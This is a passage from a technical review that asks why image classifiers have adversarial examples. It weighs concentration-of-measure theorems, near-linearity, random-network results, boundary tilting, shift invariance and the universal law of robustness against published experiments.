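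| Error rate on the sphere | z | Limit in 500 dimensions | Limit in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.26 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 1 in 10 million only slightly more than doubles the limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, with three designs and five amounts of training data, to see how close real networks come to this limit. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the limit. A network with eight layers and 29 million parameters followed the same curve as a much simpler one.

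Adversarial examples were still avoidable on this task. The simplest design, which they call the quadratic network, has a decision boundary in the shape of an ellipsoid:

α₁u₁² + … + α₅₀₀u₅₀₀² = 1

The u's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect if all 500 α's lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. When every training step used fresh points, training put all of them in that range, and no adversarial examples remained.

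With only a million training points, 325 of the 500 values were outside the range. The estimated error rate was still about 10⁻²⁰, because a random point extends a little along every axis and the wrong values average out. An attacker can undo the averaging by moving the point towards the axes with the worst values. The theorem ties robustness to the error rate, but it doesn't rule out an error rate of zero.

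### Polka dots

One objection to this is that robustness depends on the shape of the error region as well as its size. If the inputs are represented by a white sheet, one metre square, with the mistakes in red, then test error is the share of the sheet that is red, and robustness depends on how far a typical white point is from the nearest red one. If 1% of the sheet is red and forms a single dot in the middle, the average distance is about 33 centimetres. If the same amount of red is split into 10,000 evenly spaced dots, the average distance is about 3 millimetres.

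On a high-dimensional sphere, the objection fails because of concentration. The single cap is already the best arrangement, and nearly every point is close to it, so breaking it into dots can only bring more points close. This argument doesn't hold when the data extend a long way in some direction. For example, if the inputs follow a normal distribution, a flat boundary with 1% of the inputs beyond it can lie 2.33 standard deviations from the centre along the widest direction, and adding any number of narrower directions doesn't bring it closer.

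Gilmer and colleagues found that handwritten digits are stretched out in this way, with about 100 of the 784 directions accounting for most of the variation in MNIST. They drew a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variation, with 1% of the digits beyond it, and treated everything beyond it as an error. They drew another across a direction in which the digits hardly vary, and compared both with real networks.

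| Error region on MNIST | Share of digits inside it | Average distance to it (l2) |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a boundary across the widest direction | 1% | 6.59 |
| Beyond a boundary across a narrow direction | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Errors of an ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Errors of an adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

In the first row, an error region about the same size as the ordinary network's is five times as far away, so no theorem can derive that network's distance of 1.3 from its error rate alone. No trained network had the region in the first row, so a distance of 6.59 may be out of reach in practice. But adversarial training nearly quadrupled the distance while the error rate doubled, and on the sphere a higher error rate lowers the limit on distance. The adversarially trained network's true distance may be somewhat below 5.0, since attacks can miss the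 nearest error.

### Theorems for other distributions

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* extends the sphere result to every concentrated distribution. The measure of concentration is a function of distance:

α(b) = the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set with at least half the probability

By the theorem, if a classifier's test error exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. On a concentrated distribution, α(b) is tiny even for small b, so even a low test error can exceed it.

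The proof is by contradiction. If at least half of the inputs were further than b from every error, then by the definition of α, all but a share α(b) of inputs would lie within b of that half. But errors make up more than α(b) of inputs, so some of them would lie within b of that half, which contradicts the assumption. Repeating the argument extends the result to nearly all inputs. For the sphere in 500 dimensions, a standard estimate of α implies that a classifier with a test error of 1% has an error within 0.13 of half the inputs and within 0.26 of 99% of them.

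The proof assumes nothing about the classifier except the size of its error region. It covers normal distributions, uniform distributions over cubes and some discrete spaces. In the usual cases, the change needed to cause an error, relative to the size of the input, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. When the input values are independent, an attacker can also find the errors in a feasible amount of time, according to *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019).

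The theorem doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, whose error region is empty. But under the corrupted-instance definition, even the best possible classifier can fail. The lecture notes *The four worlds hypothesis* (2019) include an example in which each of n values is +m in one class and −m in the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With n = 3,072 and m = √(ln n / n), or about 0.05, a single value is almost useless for identifying the class, but the sum of all the values identifies it 99.8% of the time. An attacker who moves every value by 0.10 turns one class into an exact copy of the other, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. This is a poor model of the panda, because the altered inputs in the example are indistinguishable from the other class, while a person looking at the altered panda doesn't see a gibbon.

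#### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption closer to real images. They supposed that a generator produces each image from d random numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Many image-generating networks work this way. The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest case means that changing the random numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t. If the classifier puts no more than half of the images in any one class, then:

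share of images whose label flips within distance η ≥ 1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η²/2L²)

For η = 2L, the share is at least 83%. Whether a change of 2L is small relative to an image depends on d. If L is 1 and the images are scaled to have a typical length of √d, the change is 20% of an image's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000. The pixel count doesn't appear in the formula, so the formula gives no strong guarantee of adversarial examples for high-resolution images built from a few underlying factors.

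The altered images are also outputs of the generator, so this attack stays within the data. An attacker may gain little by leaving the data. Fawzi and colleagues show how to improve any classifier by first replacing each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce. If an attacker moves an image by a distance r, the original is still a candidate for the replacement, so the replacement is at most r from the altered input and at most 2r from the original. A successful attack on the improved classifier must therefore move the image at least half as far as an attack that stays within the data. If images came from such a generator, a better classifier could remove most of the off-data weakness in the joint argument, but no classifier could remove the weakness within the data.

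The same assumption would help explain why adversarial examples transfer. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of the generated images, the theorem still guarantees that for at least 81% of images some change of size 2L flips the output of both, though an attack designed against one classifier may not find that change.

#### Bounded densities on a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, assumed only that no class is packed too densely. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image is a point in a cube with a volume of 1. Let U be the highest probability density of a class. U is 1 when the class fills the cube evenly and grows as the class occupies less of it. If the classifier assigns the class at most half of the cube, then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance of ε, with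 a probability of at least:

1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The paper prints exp(−2πε²) in this formula, but the inequality it simplifies gives exp(−πε²).)

The inputs outside the class's region fill at least half the cube, and all but a fraction exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube lies within ε of them. Only the points in that remaining fraction are safe, and they hold at most U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the class's probability.

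| Class spread evenly over | U | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cube | 1 | 85% | 99.3% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Half the cube | 2 | 71% | 98.6% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 90% of each pixel's range, 784 pixels | 7 × 10³⁵ | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee | 92% |

The first row is a little unfair as a test, because the class fills the whole cube and the classifier assigns at most half the cube to it. The classifier therefore misclassifies at least half the class before any attack. In the second row, a classifier could get every member right, yet the guarantee at ε = 1 is still 98.6%. A distance of 1 is small in a 784-dimensional cube, where two random points are typically about 11 apart.

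The third row shows that confining a class to 90% of each pixel's range is enough to remove the guarantee at ε = 3. Such a class fills only 0.9⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, or about 10⁻³⁶, so the formula gives a huge negative number at ε = 3 and turns positive only when ε passes 5. MNIST digits also have 784 pixels, and an ordinary network's errors lie at an average distance of 1.3 from them. If real digits are at least as confined as this class, the theorem can't explain those errors.

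A class without this guarantee can still be vulnerable. Suppose two classes each fill half of this smaller cube. The theorem then applies to the smaller cube itself, and it guarantees that for at least one of the classes, 98.6% of members are misclassified or have an adversarial example within 0.9. Vulnerability therefore depends on the space between a class and the other classes as well as on the class's volume.

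For l-infinity attacks, the theorem is weak even when the data fill the cube evenly. For example, a classifier might check only whether one pixel is above 0.5. Changing every pixel by up to 8/255 can flip its output only if that pixel is within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of the cube.

### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked which distributions allow a robust classifier. Their answer depends on whether the classes are localised, meaning that most of each class's probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the input dimension grows. They call such classes "concentrated", but this property differs from concentration of measure. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere show concentration of measure without being localised on it.

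They prove that some localisation is necessary. Scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1, and suppose a classifier has a robust error of at most δ at perturbation size ε. Then at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability in a region with a volume of at most

C × exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of everything the classifier assigns to that class. An input is safe only if it lies deeper than ε inside this territory, and trimming a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional shape removes nearly all of its volume. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.02, about 10⁻²⁷ of it is left.

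The condition is less demanding than that number makes it seem, because shrinking a shape by 2% in every direction removes the same share of its volume. Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images might be localised, since people and some trained networks classify them fairly robustly. That inference is reasonable, but it implies only that the images are modestly confined in each direction.

Localisation isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region and no classifier could then tell them apart. The classes must also be separated for the following guarantee to hold. If each class k has a small region Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions, then there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ. It gives label k to everything within ε of Sₖ, with some care where these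 areas overlap. The distance is 2ε because the attacker can move an input by ε and the area given the neighbouring class's label extends ε beyond that class's region.

Pal and colleagues give an example on a sphere where the earlier theorems don't make adversarial examples unavoidable. They put one class within 0.1 of a fixed point, packed more and more densely towards it, and spread the other evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so the sphere version of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee adversarial examples. A classifier that separates the first class from the second with a flat cut is robust. If the classes are equally common, an attack of size 0.01 succeeds on only about 5% of inputs.

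The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues meet the sufficient condition too. Each class occupies a shell with no volume, and the shells are 0.3 apart, so a classifier with its boundary halfway between them is perfectly robust for any ε below 0.15. This is consistent with the limit of z/√n, which applies to classifiers that make mistakes. The theorem shows that a robust classifier exists, but in general it gives no method for finding one.

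### The case of natural images

The theorems differ in what they assume and in whether the attacker has to leave the data.

| Result | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | Where the altered input can lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Evenly spread over a sphere | Makes some errors on the sphere | On the same sphere |
| *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* | Concentrated | Test error exceeds α(b) | Among possible data |
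| Fawzi and colleagues | Outputs of a smooth generator | No class has over half the images | Among the generator's outputs |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Class density at most U on a cube | Class gets at most half the cube | Anywhere in the cube |

Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy any of these assumptions. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* leaves open whether images are concentrated. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker, and nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images. Other work, surveyed in *It Is All About Data* (2023), tries to estimate how concentrated real data sets are instead of assuming it.

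Human vision is evidence against the assumptions. Fawzi and colleagues note that if natural images came from a smooth generator with many random inputs, small changes would fool people on any classification task. If people are robust, natural images don't come from such a generator. Pal and colleagues note that people sometimes mistake a badly written 5 for a 6, yet small l2 changes rarely mislead them. They argue that a concentrated distribution would allow both only if the human error rate were extremely low. People haven't faced equally precise attacks, but their apparent robustness is hard to reconcile with a limit that applies to every classifier.

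Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practice, but they consider the theory a plausible high-level explanation of why current classifiers are vulnerable. However, adversarial training can raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to over 70%. Even if stronger attacks would lower the second figure somewhat, a limit that applies to every classifier can account for only a minority of an undefended network's failures. Geometry may well explain part of what adversarial training can't fix, but the rest of an undefended network's weakness must come from how it learns.

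## Does the near-linear behaviour of networks explain the effect of dimension?

The theorems about high-dimensional geometry explain adversarial examples by properties of the data, while the linear explanation relies on a property of the classifier and so needs no assumption about how natural pictures are distributed. Before Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it, explanations had focused on nearly the opposite idea, that networks are too irregular.

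### Adding up small changes

Suppose an attacker may change each input of a linear classifier by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to move every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every term pushes the score the same way:

change in score = ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

Here m is the average size of a weight. The l-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score can grow with n. If the attacker picked the signs at random, the change in the score would typically be smaller by a factor of roughly √n. That factor is about 28 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 inputs, and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 inputs.

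To flip the label, the attack has to cancel the classifier's ordinary score, so the size of that score matters too. The table shows the change in score divided by the ordinary score when ε is 8/255. A value above 1 means the attack succeeds.

| Assumption | 784 inputs | 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights average 0.01 in size, ordinary score is 1 | 0.25 | 47 |
| Weights are random with standard deviation 1/√n, ordinary score is 1 | 0.70 | 9.7 |
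| Weights average 0.01 in size, ordinary score is 0.001 × n | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The first row follows the original argument, in which the effect grows in proportion to n. The second uses weights of the usual initial size, and the effect grows only with √n. In the third, each added input carries as much evidence about the class as the existing ones, and dimension makes no difference. We can't tell from the arithmetic which row is closest to a trained network.

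### One-step attacks and transfer

If a network is nearly linear, an attacker should be able to fool it with one step. The step uses the gradient, which lists how fast the network's error changes with each input value and takes the place of a linear model's weights. This attack made a network label the panda a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work because engineers choose components that respond almost linearly to make networks easier to train.

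The one-step attack is exact on a linear classifier. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong when the attack could change each pixel by a quarter of its range. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the picture, misclassified 87% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, and its average confidence in the wrong labels was 97%. When the researchers moved one digit steadily further in the attack direction, the network's class scores followed nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. This is further evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets of the input space.

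They also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence falls with distance from a stored pattern. It still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. So a less linear response can at least prevent confident mistakes. But such networks generalise poorly, and the researchers couldn't train deeper versions well.

The linear explanation could also account for transfer between networks, since a perturbation would only need to point roughly along a second network's gradient to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks often agree on the wrong label because they all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. They tested this with adversarial examples made for a deep network. When a linear classifier also got one wrong, it chose the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the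 time, compared with 54.3% for an RBF network.

They concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but doesn't explain all of it. Even the RBF network's 54.3% is far above the 11% expected from choosing at random among the nine wrong labels. The RBF network also matched the linear classifier's label 53.6% of the time, which they took as a sign that it is partly linear. But both figures could also result from some digits looking alike.

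### Gradients that grow with the picture

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended the linear calculation to deep networks and corrected its estimate of how fast vulnerability grows with input dimension. They doubted that the data caused the vulnerability, because a higher-resolution photograph should be easier to classify.

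For a small step, an l-infinity attack increases a network's error by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Widening a layer adds paths from the input to the output, but standard starting weights are smaller when a neuron has more inputs. These two effects cancel, so the l2 norm of an output's gradient does not depend on the input dimension, the depth or the widths of the layers. If a gradient with this fixed norm is spread evenly over n input values, each entry is about 1/√n in size, and the absolute values add up to about √n.

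So an untrained network of almost any design matches the second row of the table. The result also holds for l2 attacks if the attacker's l2 limit grows with √n, which keeps the typical change per pixel the same.

To see whether this still holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to as many as 256 pixels across by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy on pictures without adversarial changes didn't depend on size, but the summed gradient grew in proportion to √n. Adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually stopped it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

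In a separate test on pictures of ordinary size, a network's vulnerability was almost a function of its average gradient norm, regardless of training method. This is good evidence that the near-linear part of a network's response matters, but it covers only very small steps. The attacks in that test changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255. In the enlargement experiment the limit was 0.08%, about a fifth of the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store.

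They also found that during training the gradients shrank on the training pictures and grew on the test pictures, and the gap widened as √n. They suggest that networks go back to something like their untrained behaviour away from the training points. The test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures, so being new to the network was enough to bring the large gradients back, even without a distribution shift.

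### Before any training

Other researchers have proved that untrained networks already have adversarial examples close to almost any input. A linear score with n inputs and random weights of standard deviation 1/√n shows the basic reason. The weights have a norm of about 1, and the score of an input x is typically about ‖x‖/√n, because most of the terms cancel. The decision boundary is therefore only about ‖x‖/√n away, which is 3.6% of the input's norm when n is 784 and 0.26% when n is 150,528.

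In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that nearly the same distance is enough for random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that few active neurons drop to 0 within a small ball around the input, so the slope of the output stays above a fixed minimum throughout the ball. The output is small, so an attacker who keeps moving downhill soon brings it to zero.

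Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for a random two-layer network. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. They attributed it to the networks being nearly linear, meaning that the gradient barely changes between the input and the adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that concentration of measure explains how common adversarial examples are, but not why a one-step attack finds them.

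Convolutional networks were harder to analyse. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) showed that they also have adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) then showed that a single gradient step can find them at a smaller distance from the input, matching the distance in Daniely and Schacham's result.

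Some of these theorems don't strictly apply to networks of practical size. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the width of every layer to exceed at least the 240th power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. They also prove that random networks become almost constant when deep enough, and an almost constant function has no adversarial examples. But ordinary-sized random networks seem to follow the same scaling. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports attacks on 200 random networks at each input dimension, and the distances to adversarial examples scaled as the paper's theory predicted.

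These results are evidence that adversarial examples can exist without distribution shift. An untrained network has no training distribution for an input to depart from, and Daniely and Schacham's theorem applies to any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists.

However, an untrained network is no better than guessing, so its adversarial examples change its predictions without adding errors to an accurate classifier. We still need to explain why accurate classifiers are fragile. Training could in principle remove the initial sensitivity. The joint argument suggests that the sensitivity remains because training never adjusts weights in directions that the data leave unconstrained. The theorems therefore show that a network can be fragile without any distribution shift, but a shift might still help to explain why the fragility remains after training.

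There is less evidence about trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell odd digits from even ones, after scaling each image vector to a length of 28. For most digits they found an adversarial example within a few units of the original, while the theory for random weights suggests a distance of around 1. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are vulnerable for that reason.

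### Boundaries tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the linear explanation. They argue that high dimension doesn't make a linear classifier fragile, because the ordinary score grows along with the attack's effect, as in the third row of the table.

They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at two resolutions, 28 by 28 pixels and 200 by 200. The error rate was 2.7% at both. To make the classifier misread 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an l2 length of 4.6 at the low resolution and 31 at the high one. The typical change per pixel was almost the same, 0.16 and 0.155, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

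This seems to contradict the √n growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured, but the two experiments used different learning methods. Tanay and Griffin used a support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to separate the classes by the widest possible margin. Its weights are a combination of the training pictures, so pixels that always match get matching weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used networks, which start with random weights. If several inputs of a fully connected layer are copies of one pixel, gradient descent adjusts their weights by the same amount, so the initial random differences between them remain. An attacker can exploit those differences by moving the copies in opposite directions.

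That can only be part of the answer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used convolutional networks, whose shared filters make the argument less exact, and they saw much the same growth on photographs that were originally high-resolution.

Tanay and Griffin's second argument uses an artificial task with two classes of 100 by 100 pictures. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 pictures of each class separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. The smallest change that brings a picture to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, and a person would also call that picture halfway between the classes. So this classifier has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

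The example refutes the claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to produce adversarial examples, but not the weaker claim, also made by Goodfellow and colleagues, that a linear model can have them if it has enough inputs. It also doesn't show that linearity is harmless in networks trained on photographs. The example works because 5,000 pixels all carry the same clear signal, which is rare in real tasks.

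Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by the angle of the classification boundary. They compare each linear classifier with one that assigns a picture to the class whose average picture is nearest, and measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between the two weight vectors. A boundary can tilt a long way in a direction where the data hardly vary, because almost no picture changes sides.

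Even in two dimensions, tilting a classifier's boundary can bring it much closer to the data while changing few labels. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other, and the boundary passes through their centre. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees away from the narrow direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. But for a point 1 unit from the centre in the wide direction, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16.

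So a boundary can lie close to the data even in low dimensions, but high dimension is still needed to explain why random noise does so little harm. In the two-dimensional example, a random step of length 0.3 would cross the tilted boundary about a third of the time. With 3,072 dimensions and an equally close boundary, a random step of the same length would almost never cross it.

To see what makes a boundary tilt, they replaced 5% of the black-and-white pictures with pure noise, which made the labels on those pictures meaningless. The boundary of an SVM that was allowed to get some training pictures wrong tilted by only 3 degrees. When the SVM had to fit every picture, the boundary tilted by 87 degrees, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations were enough to fool it. Both classifiers were linear and had the same inputs, so neither linearity nor dimension alone explains the difference.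 High dimension still contributed, because a classifier can fit hundreds of meaningless labels only if it has many spare directions to tilt in.

This mechanism resembles leftover weights, but it doesn't require the data to have directions with no variation. On the 3s and 7s, weakly regularised classifiers tilted in directions where the digits varied slightly, never where they didn't vary at all. Natural pictures vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting applies to them better than leftover weights do.

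Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same overfitting. Transfer is hard to explain this way, since the decision boundaries of networks that overfit different training pictures should tilt in different directions. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

### Networks that ignore position

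The design of a trained network can also decide whether dimension matters. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks that give a picture the same label wherever its contents sit, with anything pushed off one edge reappearing at the other. This property is called shift invariance, and convolutional networks have it to varying degrees. (The shift here is a movement of the picture, not a distribution shift.)

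Their simplest task has two training pictures, one of a white dot and one of a black dot, both on grey. With grey as 0, the white dot is +1 and the black dot is −1. A fully connected network can use the dot's own pixel, and an attacker has to change that pixel by 1 to reach the boundary. A linear classifier that ignores position can use only the total brightness, which is also +1 or −1. If the picture has d pixels, the attacker can bring the total to 0 by changing every pixel by 1/d, which is an l2 distance of 1/√d. This distance is 0.036 for a 28 by 28 picture and 0.0045 for a 224 by 224 one.

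Singla and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide convolutional network learns this brightness rule, and real convolutional networks behaved almost the same way. Changing the fully connected network's answer took a change of about 1 at every picture size. Both networks were given the same pictures, with the same number of inputs, so dimension made networks fragile on this task only in combination with shift invariance.

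This is consistent with the finding that a network's design hardly affects its gradients at initialization. The distance to the boundary depends on the score as well as the gradient, and shift invariance limits how large a score the trained network can reach for a given gradient.

The effect also appeared on real data. On MNIST, Singla and colleagues compared networks that differed only in how strongly they ignored a digit's position. The share of digits that kept their predicted label when moved ranged from 15% to 98% across the networks, and the networks with higher shares were less robust. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was less shift-invariant than later ones and more robust. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the ImageNet networks differ in many other ways.

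Shift invariance doesn't always reduce robustness. When the two classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, the convolutional network was more robust than the fully connected one. Its adversarial examples were 0.25 to 0.33 away from the original inputs, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for the fully connected network.

Singla and colleagues suspect that the margin between the classes matters more than the dimension of the data. They tested this on a fully connected network, using data with 50, 100 or 200 independent directions of variation in each class. When the guaranteed margin was zero, the average distance to an adversarial example fell from 0.106 with 50 directions to 0.060 with 200. When they raised the margin to about 0.4, the distance fell only from 0.181 to 0.170. The input dimension was 2,000 throughout, so the test varied the number of directions in which the data spread, not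 the number of inputs to the network.

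## Is the cause a shortage of model capacity or of training data?

Tanay and Griffin's decision boundary tilted because the classifier was flexible enough to fit meaningless labels, which suggests that vulnerable models have too much capacity. Other researchers argue that a robust classifier has to be more complex than an ordinary one and that most models are too simple. A third group attributes the vulnerability to a shortage of training data, since a dataset large enough for accuracy may be too small for robustness.

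### Too much capacity or too little?

Overfitting is the older explanation. According to *Security Matters* (2018), Szegedy and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, but later work found that simple, low-capacity models are even more vulnerable.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) offers some support for each view. Among networks with ordinary training, those of intermediate size were the most robust, perhaps because the largest ones had begun to overfit. With adversarial training, robustness to one-step attacks kept rising with size, and robustness to stronger attacks mostly did too. So the effect of extra capacity depends on how the network is trained.

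*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) explains why robustness might need more capacity. Suppose a straight line separates two classes of points. To resist l-infinity attacks, a classifier must give the right label to everything in a small square around each point. If some squares cross the line, only a more complicated boundary will separate the two classes of squares.

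They tested this by repeatedly doubling the size of a small MNIST network. For adversarial training they used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps while staying within the allowed perturbation size. The smallest networks could learn to read digits with ordinary training, but with adversarial training they gave every picture the same label. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read from the published graph that robust accuracy jumps from about 10%, the accuracy of always guessing the same digit, to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters. It reaches about 95% at 3 million.

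A network can be too small for adversarial training to work, but it doesn't follow that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they are small. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues used for their main results had 99.2% accuracy after ordinary training, which fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack. After adversarial training, the same design kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, so ordinary training had left it vulnerable even though it had enough capacity to be robust.

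### Tasks where simple classifiers must be fragile

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks in which a shortage of capacity is provably the obstacle to robustness. In one of them, the label is +1 or −1, and each of n input values equals the label 51% of the time and its opposite 49% of the time. A linear classifier can add up the values and output the sign of the total. With n = 100,000, the total averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so mistakes are extremely rare.

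An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can move the total by 50,000. A linear classifier that adds up fewer values limits how far the attacker can move its total, but it is also less accurate. With only one value, which the attack can't flip, it is right 51% of the time. No linear classifier is both robust and accurate on this task, but a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 undoes the attack completely and is as accurate as before.

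Rounding adds little complexity to a classifier, so Nakkiran gave a second example with a much larger gap in complexity. The input is a string of bits plus one extra number, and the label is a function of the bits that takes exponentially long to compute. The extra number is ε if the label is 1 and 0 otherwise, so an ordinary classifier can read the label from it. The number is a non-robust feature because a small perturbation can switch it between these values. If an attacker does this, a classifier has to compute the label from the bits.

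Nakkiran acknowledges that such a task is unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that the function would only need to be too hard for networks of the size now in use. The constructions may also explain why adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. In the first task, linear classifiers have to trade accuracy for robustness, even though a slightly more complex classifier can have both. The proofs can't show whether photographs resemble either task, which has to be tested empirically.

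### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's result covers a much wider class of models. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that a model's output can change per unit of l2 distance. For a model with p parameters that closely fits n noisy training examples with d input values each, they prove that, up to constants and logarithms:

L ≥ √(nd / p)

Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly, with L around 1, takes about n × d. The law has three main assumptions:

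- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. On random inputs, the output of any smooth function must stay within about L/√d of its average. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify.
- The labels contain some noise, and the model's training error is below the noise level, so it has memorised part of the noise.
- The output changes smoothly with the parameters, and no parameter is enormous.

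The proof starts with one fixed function and labels chosen at random from +1 and −1. The function's outputs cluster around one value, so they can't often be near both +1 and −1. The probability that the function matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the probability that any of them matches all the labels is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). That probability is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

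In higher dimensions, smooth functions vary less from one random input to another, so a model needs more parameters to fit arbitrary labels smoothly.

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so n × d is about 47 million. But the digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead. The table gives √(nd/p) for several choices.

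| Parameters | Effective dimension 15 | Effective dimension 150 | All 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 3.9 | 12 | 28 |
| 200,000 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 15 |
| 3 million | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 47 million | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these effective dimensions, the law predicts that a smooth fit needs 1 million to 10 million parameters. Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The prediction is much closer to this result than the 60,000 parameters an ordinary fit would require, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The law concerns l2 distance and training error, whereas the experiment measured l-infinity robustness on new digits. Bubeck and Sellke also had to guess how noisy the labels are.

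The theorem may not apply to a data set this small. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates it with explicit constants. If about 2% of labels coded as +1 or −1 are wrong, that version holds with 95% confidence only with more than 3 million examples.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. They assume that the data has an effective dimension in the thousands, but they also cite a published estimate of about 40. That figure would lower the requirement to roughly 560 million parameters, and networks of that size already existed. The prediction is too sensitive to the assumed dimension to count as evidence that ImageNet networks are too small.

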